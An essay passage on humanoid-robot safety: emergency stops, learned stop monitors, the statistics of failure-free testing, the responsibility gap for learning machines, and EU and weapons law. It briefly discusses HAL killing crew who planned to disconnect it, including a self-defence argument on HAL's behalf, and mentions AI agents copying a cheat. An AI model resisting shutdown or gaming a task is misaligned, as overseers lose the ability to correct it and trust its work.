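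A limit on motor speed doesn't solve this problem, because a falling robot gets its speed from gravity. If a rigid pole 1.6 metres tall topples over, its top hits the ground at nearly 7 metres per second. A robot would probably fold up and land more slowly, but still much faster than 250 millimetres per second.

The American company Agility Robotics therefore changed what the button does on its humanoid robot, Digit. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors now keep their power until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling. A safe stop therefore depends on Digit completing a movement, which it can fail to do.

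Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied when a humanoid robot is likely to stop safely. Their robot, a Unitree G1, picked up an object from a cart, carried it elsewhere and put it down. To stop, it had to return to a standing position with its arms at its sides. The researchers recorded the robot at work, then simulated a stop from many moments in the recordings. They counted a moment as unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit something. Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, when moving its arms back could knock them into something.

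They then trained a neural network to recognise unsafe moments so that the robot could stop before it reached one. On five new runs with the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but misclassified 30% of the safe ones as unsafe.

In simulation, a stricter setting caught over 99% of unsafe moments but also raised a false alarm at 38% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that this setting would satisfy a recognised industrial safety level. The program that decides when to take over is a learned network, so its makers have a measured success rate rather than a proof, unlike in the staircase example, where that program is simple enough to prove correct.

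Existing standards don't cover this problem well. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. Development began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft, which still has to go through wider comment and a vote. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't have covered the robots that kicked children at an amusement park and a museum. A second part,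 on integrating such robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027, and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people.

Companies aren't waiting for the international standard either. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without the barriers that earlier models needed. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary. Sitting is sensible because the robot can fall over, but the protection works only if the robot detects the person.

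### How much can failure-free tests establish?

Where nobody can prove that a robot will stay within a limit, developers have to test it. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would make that record only 5% likely:

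(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. "95% confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without failing at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

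A failure rate of 1% would be terrible for a robot that passes a staircase 50 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, day and night, that would take one robot nearly six years, or 100 robots about three weeks. If a single trial failed, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a robot with a deterministic policy passes the same cup in the same place 300 times, and its sensors give the same readings each time, the developers have effectively run only one trial. To learn more, they have to vary the cups, the lighting and the people.

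The calculation also assumes that the robot will work in the same mix of conditions it was tested in. Suppose it never failed in three million trials on dry floors. If it is then used where one floor in ten is wet, and it fails half the time on wet floors, its failure rate will be 5%. Another three million trials on dry floors wouldn't reveal this. Bellot and colleagues formalise the same problem in a theorem about systems whose aims an observer already knows.

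Sun and colleagues measured an effect like this in simulation. When they made the floor grip more strongly than it had in training, their network detected 74.7% of unsafe moments, down from 88.8%. With the extra grip, a foot that would have slipped a little stuck instead, and the robot's momentum tipped it over.

Operating experience has the same limitation. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even without a dangerous failure, that record would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours, while performance level d requires less than once in a million hours. Earlier Digits also had to stay behind barriers, so their record is poor evidence of how Digit 5 will behave next to people.

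This is why engineers try to put the guarantee in a simple component. They can work out how often a brake circuit fails by testing its parts, and add a second circuit in case the first breaks. Nobody can do the same for a large neural network, because its failures depend on the situations the robot encounters rather than on parts wearing out.

### Harm within the limits

A care robot could hand an old man the wrong pills while staying within every limit on speed, force and distance, because the movement is the same as for the right pills. Physical limits therefore can't rule out harm that depends on what an object is, who receives it or what someone has told the robot.

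Part 2 of ISO 10218 acknowledges that a small hot bolt may be a more harmful load than a large box of tissues (ISO, 2025). The standard also excludes healthcare, household use and places open to the public, where mistakes like the one with the pills are most likely.

Developers may overlook such harm. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies that were developing AI systems. The interviewees thought of harm mainly as physical harm to people and paid little attention to social and emotional effects. The study is small and older than today's robot models, but developers who think of safety as not hitting anyone could easily miss the risk of a robot handing over the wrong pills.

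The development lead at a small healthcare software company said in an interview that the company had removed some functions to make its system more predictable, and had then seen fewer unexplained results. The same remedy would work here. Another interviewee dealt with unpredictability by using their system only in confined spaces.

The care robot's makers could similarly take away its ability to choose medicines. A locked dispenser could release only the pills on the man's prescription, at the right time, and only after scanning his wristband. The robot could then carry them in any way. If the pharmacist had filled the dispenser correctly and the man was wearing his own wristband, the dispenser would guarantee that the pills matched the prescription, but not that the prescription was right.

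This restriction makes the robot less useful, since it can no longer fetch an aspirin for a visitor with a headache. Its makers would also need separate devices for bleach, the gas cooker, and so on. For dangers they haven't thought of, they still depend on the robot's judgement, which they can test but not guarantee.

Limits also can't make a robot act. A robot standing still in a corridor obeys its speed limit, but a patient waiting for it to bring her heart drug may die. Her safety requires a different kind of bound, such as a timer on the dispenser that calls a nurse if nobody has collected the drug by nine o'clock.

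## Who is responsible for what nobody foresaw?

Tests and physical limits can't prevent every failure, so some robots will do harm that nobody foresaw. Someone then has to pay for the damage, and people will usually want someone to blame. Deciding who pays is a separate problem from deciding who is to blame, and much of the disagreement about learning machines comes from confusing the two.

### The responsibility gap

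Responsibility for ordinary things is fairly simple to assign. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the curtains, its owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias explains this rule in terms of control. An operating manual specifies what a machine will do, so the person using it can decide what happens. If the machine does something else, the user has lost that control because the product is flawed.

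Matthias argues that learning machines break this rule:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. That requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do about them.
2. When a machine changes its own rules as it works, neither its makers nor its users can predict or control everything it does.
3. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for some of the harm such machines cause.

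One of Matthias's examples is an imaginary, more advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO. It experiments with its walk, learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, and runs into a small child. Sony didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on. Matthias adds that people won't give up machines that learn, because simpler machines can't do many of their jobs.

The second premise fits the robot dog better than it fits most current robot models, whose weights are frozen. But their makers still have to test a model to find out what it has learned, as Matthias points out about neural networks in general.

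The first premise is more doubtful, because it is unclear how much a person must foresee. Nobody would excuse a man who throws bricks off a roof because he doesn't know whom he will hit. Similarly, Sony could have foreseen that a robot free to change its walk might run into someone, even if it could not have foreseen the gallop. Matthias considers a similar reply about lifts that learn. He answers that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without having a guarantee or knowing which accident will happen. The gap is therefore narrower than he suggests. It remains where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or where everyone knew the risk and took reasonable care.

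### Can people close the gap?

The most direct reply is that the makers chose to release a machine whose behaviour they couldn't foresee. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without warning its buyers. But this doesn't settle whether a manufacturer is responsible if it gave a clear warning and took every reasonable precaution.

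Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that a harm can be acceptable in such cases even if nobody is to blame for it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay by the philosopher Zac Cogley in The Gradient, illustrates their view with the example of a bridge. If engineers rightly designed the bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would similarly allow military robots that endangered civilians less than an all-human army would, if the risk was as low as technology allowed.

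Someone can also accept responsibility in advance. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that, in war, a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a robot does. This works well for money, because a promise to pay creates a duty to pay, but less well for blame, because volunteering to go to prison for a robot's crime doesn't make an officer guilty of it.

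Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they did nothing wrong and never volunteered to take responsibility. The keeper of a tiger, for example, must often pay if it escapes from a well-built cage. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes it harder to see how much strict liability solves. It can let an injured child's parents get compensation without anyone proving that Sony should have foreseen the gallop.

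John Danaher, a legal scholar whom Cogley discusses, predicts that when a robot causes harm nobody foresaw, people will still want to punish someone, even if no one deserves it, and may pick on a programmer who did nothing wrong. Danaher also considers making commanders strictly liable for what their robots do. That would encourage commanders to use robots carefully, but as Cogley points out in answer to a similar proposal, finding someone to hold accountable is different from finding someone who deserves it.

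### Could HAL be guilty of murder?

If no person deserves the blame, perhaps the machine does. Dennett (2020) considers what it would take for a machine to deserve blame in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it.

Murder requires a guilty mind, and Dennett argues that a guilty mind doesn't require feelings, since courts don't acquit cold-blooded killers for feeling nothing. It does require purposes and beliefs, and Dennett thinks that many programs already have simple versions of both. When IBM's Deep Blue won a chess game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, its designers had not found the winning moves. Dennett therefore credits Deep Blue with the win, just as he credits Kasparov, and not Kasparov's teachers, with Kasparov's wins.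 This is a good argument against Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are always the programmer's.

Even so, Deep Blue could not be guilty of anything, because nothing it could do in a chess game was morally wrong. Dennett argues that a morally responsible machine would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it could notice what it was doing, criticise it and change. It would also need to know enough about human life to understand how its actions affected people.

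A machine that met these conditions could also have an excuse. HAL might have suffered something like an emotional breakdown. Its training might have amounted to brainwashing. Dennett would test for this by asking whether HAL could still respond to reasons and new evidence. Or HAL might have acted in self-defence. Dennett would argue, if he were HAL's lawyer, that disconnecting it was like putting someone into a coma against their will, and that HAL may not have known it could wake up again.

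The galloping robot dog comes nowhere near meeting these conditions, since it doesn't know that children can be hurt. Language models come closer because they can discuss their own goals and other people's welfare, though what they write may not reflect what determines their actions. The brainwashing excuse also makes it harder to blame a model instead of its developers. If training had left the model unable to respond to any reason for stopping, under Dennett's test it would be less responsible, and more of the responsibility would fall on the people who trained it.

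### Would it help to punish a robot?

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who had warned that it might attack the wrong targets, or the officer who sent it, who had not ordered the attack. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, he argued, because it couldn't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unjust, since someone ought to accept responsibility for the deaths.

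Cogley replies that future robots could deserve punishment even if they felt no pain. Any robot that works among people will make mistakes, so he thinks engineers should give it "machine guilt", a state in which it registers that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and revises its judgements accordingly. A robot that responded to blame this way, and could tell people so, would deserve blame within the area it was trained for. Punishing it could teach it, deter other robots and express condemnation. Cogley grants that disabling a robot that can't be harmed may not strictly count as punishment, but thinks it could have the same effects.

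Some of these effects are plausible. For example, Vaid's AI agents copied a cheat less often if a reviewer had rejected it. People may also be willing to treat a robot as accountable. Cogley describes a study in which a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that people had lost a game. Sixty-five percent of participants held it at least partly accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable.

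Cogley himself raises the best objection: engineers could build a robot that corrects itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong, so punishment would teach it nothing more. Destroying one robot would also do little good if 1,000 others ran the same software. The remaining reason to punish a robot is the benefit to people, but a crowd that has watched a robot being crushed may feel that justice has been done and lose interest in who decided to sell it.

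### How EU law separates fixed machines from learning ones

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from its inputs, how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A welding arm that repeats a fixed sequence therefore falls outside the Act. A robot with a learned policy falls within the definition even if it stops learning before release, because the definition allows but doesn't require systems to adapt after release.

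The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an outside body to assess certain safety parts before sale. The rule covers parts with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to keep people safe, for example by detecting them and stopping the robot. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions.

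| Machine | AI system under the AI Act? | "Self-evolving" under the Machinery Regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| An arm that follows hand-written rules | No | No |
| A robot whose learned policy is frozen | Yes | Unclear |
| A robot that keeps learning at work | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is unclear because a frozen network has learned but can't learn any more. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term and that its meaning is disputed. Whether the term covers frozen networks matters a great deal to manufacturers, since many of the networks that detect people are frozen.

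The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines to assess the hazards they can foresee from the way they intend the machine to develop. That assessment can't cover behavior nobody expected, so the control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, whatever it learns. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must allow its safety decisions to be recorded, and those records must be kept for a year.

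In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry bodies asked for a delay, partly because they feared that people would interpret the new requirements differently. After lawmakers changed the rules on AI, EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, confirmed that the regulation's starting date is still January 20, 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, made those changes. It postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also provided that most of those requirements will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

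Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a man stepping out from behind boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver can't prove that it wasn't driver error. The Machinery Regulation's record-keeping rule may help from January if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But those records are only meant for manufacturers to show the authorities that they complied, and the rule gives the driver no right to see them.

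### A home robot learns a bad habit

Suppose a family buys a home robot in March 2027. In June, the manufacturer sends an update that lets it adjust its walk to save power. Over several weeks it learns to hurry, much like Matthias's robot dog, and starts rushing around the corner into the hall. The family get used to this and keep out of its way. One evening a visitor steps out of the bathroom, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her wrist. None of the robot's parts had failed, and nobody had programmed or foreseen its habit of rushing.

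The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, so it may not apply. The visitor would rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

She can claim even though she didn't buy the robot, and she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive counts software as a product, so it doesn't matter that the problem was in the update rather than a motor.

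A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias, by contrast, treated a machine's ability to behave unexpectedly as a reason to excuse its maker.

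Unexpected behavior isn't automatically a defect. If the robot had learned to dust the shelves from right to left, and the visitor had tripped over it in broad daylight, she would probably lose her case. It is much easier to call a robot unsafe if it rushes around blind corners.

Proving it could still be hard, because the evidence is in the robot's data. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

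The company might reply that the robot was safe when it left the factory. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps that control as long as it can send updates. Even if the family had told the robot to hurry, the company would owe the visitor the full amount, though it might be able to recover some of it from the family.

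The company's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the robot was under its control. Member states may disallow this defence in some cases. The defect seems to be that the update let a robot change its speed near people without any limit, rather than this robot's habit of rushing around this corner, because the company could have prevented the accident without predicting the habit. Perhaps nobody could have discovered the habit, but an engineer could have found the missing limit in an afternoon. If the visitor wins, the company pays for her wrist, but the court doesn't have to find that anyone at the company deserves blame.

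### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

Compensation is a poor remedy when a weapon kills the wrong people, and the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both exclude military systems. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

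The definition concerns a weapon's effects, not its every movement. As the Red Cross uses the term, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so the person who activates it never knows exactly what it will strike or when. A missile-defence system on a ship at sea may fire at a moment nobody chose, but its crew can know that it will hit only fast incoming objects. A weapon that kept learning after launch what counts as a target would be a clear candidate for the ban.

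The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects can't be foreseen, because commanders must be able to judge whether an attack will spare civilians as the law requires. On this view, commanders shouldn't use a weapon if they can't foresee its effects, so they can't use that lack of foresight as an excuse afterwards. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and the length of time.

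States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for binding rules by 2026. The following month, the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for their 2026 review conference. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York, with Russia voting against. The expert group works by consensus, so one state can block a text that almost all others support.
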